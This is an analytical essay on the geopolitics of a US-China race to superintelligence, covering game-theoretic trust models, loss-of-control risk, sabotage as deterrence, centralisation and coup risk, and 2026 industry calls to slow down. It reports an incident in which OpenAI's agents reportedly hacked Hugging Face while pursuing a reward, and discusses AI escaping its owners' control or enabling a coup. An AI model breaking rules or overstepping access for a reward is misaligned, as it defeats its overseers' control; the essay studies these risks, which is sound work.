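Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions behind the race to build superintelligence. The first is that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. If both are true, China would have to treat an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished, perhaps with a limited strike that it hoped would not lead to nuclear war.

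They describe three ways the United States might avoid this. China might not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely at this scale. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no spare time for safety. Espionage creates a similar trap, because China keeps up if it can steal the model's weights and has more reason to attack if it cannot.

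A successful project would then have to control its system. A system strong enough to defeat every army would also threaten its owner if it stopped obeying. Katzke and Futerman add that only very rapid progress could produce such an advantage, since rivals would match slower progress, and that rapid progress leaves the least time to develop controls. Developers already have trouble controlling current systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites investigations of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward.

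Many people describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it believes the other will too. They illustrate this with made-up scores, shown here with the American score first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
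| **The US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the probability that China holds back is *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better if *q* is more than one in nine, so even slight trust would be enough. But this result depends heavily on the score of 2 for racing alone. If a lone racer scored 9, the United States would have to think China more likely than not to hold back. If it scored more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and trust would not help.

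The disagreement is therefore about how bad it would be to win. The more officials expect to lose control of superintelligence, the less they will value racing alone. Katzke and Futerman admit that a government could rationally accept a terrible risk. In their example, the United States goes ahead despite a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, because it sees a 20% chance that China would otherwise build one with equally bad results. That 10% is more than 30,000 times the highest risk the physicist Arthur Compton would accept that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, which Hendrycks and colleagues give as three in a million.

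*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. Such models can show that restraint is possible, but governments would still need to check that the other side was keeping its promise. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary civilian AI. Their argument is less convincing while companies develop frontier models in the same data centres that serve their customers.

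Aschenbrenner thinks a strong American lead would make AI safer, because the United States could use part of the lead for safety work and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would not attack first and Washington would prioritise safety once ahead. They also doubt that China is racing, but warn that an American crash programme could persuade it to start. The safety argument for a lead holds only if the leader is willing to let the lead shrink, and a government that had spent trillions of dollars on being first would be under pressure to keep it.

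### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to stop a bid for superintelligence by less drastic means than war. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A worried state would start with spying. It could then bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with training data or weights, or use hackers to quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. If every major power expected this, none would try to build superintelligence alone.

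*Superintelligence Strategy* criticises the commission's proposal by name but describes a more extreme plan, in which a desert compound receives chips under the Defense Production Act and is meant to secure a "strategic monopoly". The commission proposed contracts with companies and did not mention a compound. The criticism fits Aschenbrenner's project better. A large, isolated site would be easy to see and hit, and burying it would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Training spread across many commercial data centres would be harder to stop in one attack.

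*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that this kind of deterrence is stable only if states can see and reach each other's projects. Security would have to keep out terrorists but let in a rival's spies. If developers later needed far fewer chips, a state might not find a rival's project in time. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over research that seems harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. By then it might be too late to stop the project, and governments would have very little time to avoid a mistake.

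Planners therefore have to consider the risk of sabotage, but sabotage is not a reliable way for a rival state to slow a crash programme. The rival could attack an ordinary commercial data centre by mistake or fail to notice the programme at all.

### One project or several

If the United States built superintelligence and kept control of it, a few people might gain enormous power. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat foreign armies could also help its controllers carry out a coup at home, which could undermine the usual aim of an American project, protecting democracy from a Chinese victory. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme case in which progress is so fast that the first project to build AGI decides what happens next for the world. The project could share its power, but nobody else could force it to. Forethought acknowledges that this is speculative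 and depends on how fast and concentrated progress is.

Several companies can check one another because customers, regulators and governments can turn to other models. The leaders of a single project would have fewer competitors and more secrets. Aschenbrenner trusts the courts, the Constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders, because these have long restrained a military that could already seize power. His argument is weaker if AI systems replace many of the people whose refusal would stop a coup. The government could reduce this risk by giving Congress, judges and outside inspectors real access to the project from the beginning. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven features to make a government project safer, in case one is started.

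Hadshar and Davidson argue that a merger would also change the race. It might end the competition between American companies, which tempts all of them to save time on safety. A faster American project could gain a large enough lead to slow down, or it could push China to speed up. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it "very unclear" whether centralisation would be good or bad. It tentatively concludes that centralisation would be harmful on balance because it would concentrate power, and it recommends work on safeguards that would help with either one project or several. This position is reasonable while nobody knows how quickly AI will advance, because merging the companies would be much harder to reverse than improving their security.

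### The 2026 calls to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies asked for the opposite of a crash programme. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment.

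It makes sense that the companies started by letting in evaluators, because a developer can do that on its own but falls behind its competitors if it slows down alone. Aschenbrenner's merged project would solve this problem within the United States, because one director could delay a training run without losing to an American competitor. A supervised agreement between separate companies might achieve the same thing with less concentration of power, though neither arrangement would bind China.

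Tooze describes an immediate suspicion that the company heads were spreading fear to get rules that would protect their fragile monopoly. The conservative website Townhall (2026) makes a similar point and praises the administration for treating the industry's requests for regulation with scepticism. The suspicion is fair, because a limit on new models could help the companies that are already ahead. But new models may still need more testing, and outside evaluators could help establish whether they do.

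The Trump administration replied that coming second is the greater danger. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Jay Clayton argues that the leading country is better placed to deal with dangers, and this is true of some dangers. For example, a country with the best hacking model can find and repair weaknesses in its banks and power stations before an enemy has a comparable tool.

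Clayton's argument does not hold for accidents with the leading model. If developers cannot control a new system, finishing it sooner only makes the danger arrive sooner. How long the United States can spend on testing depends on its lead over China, and the evidence on that lead is mixed. The administration has not published an estimate of how many months of delay would be too many.
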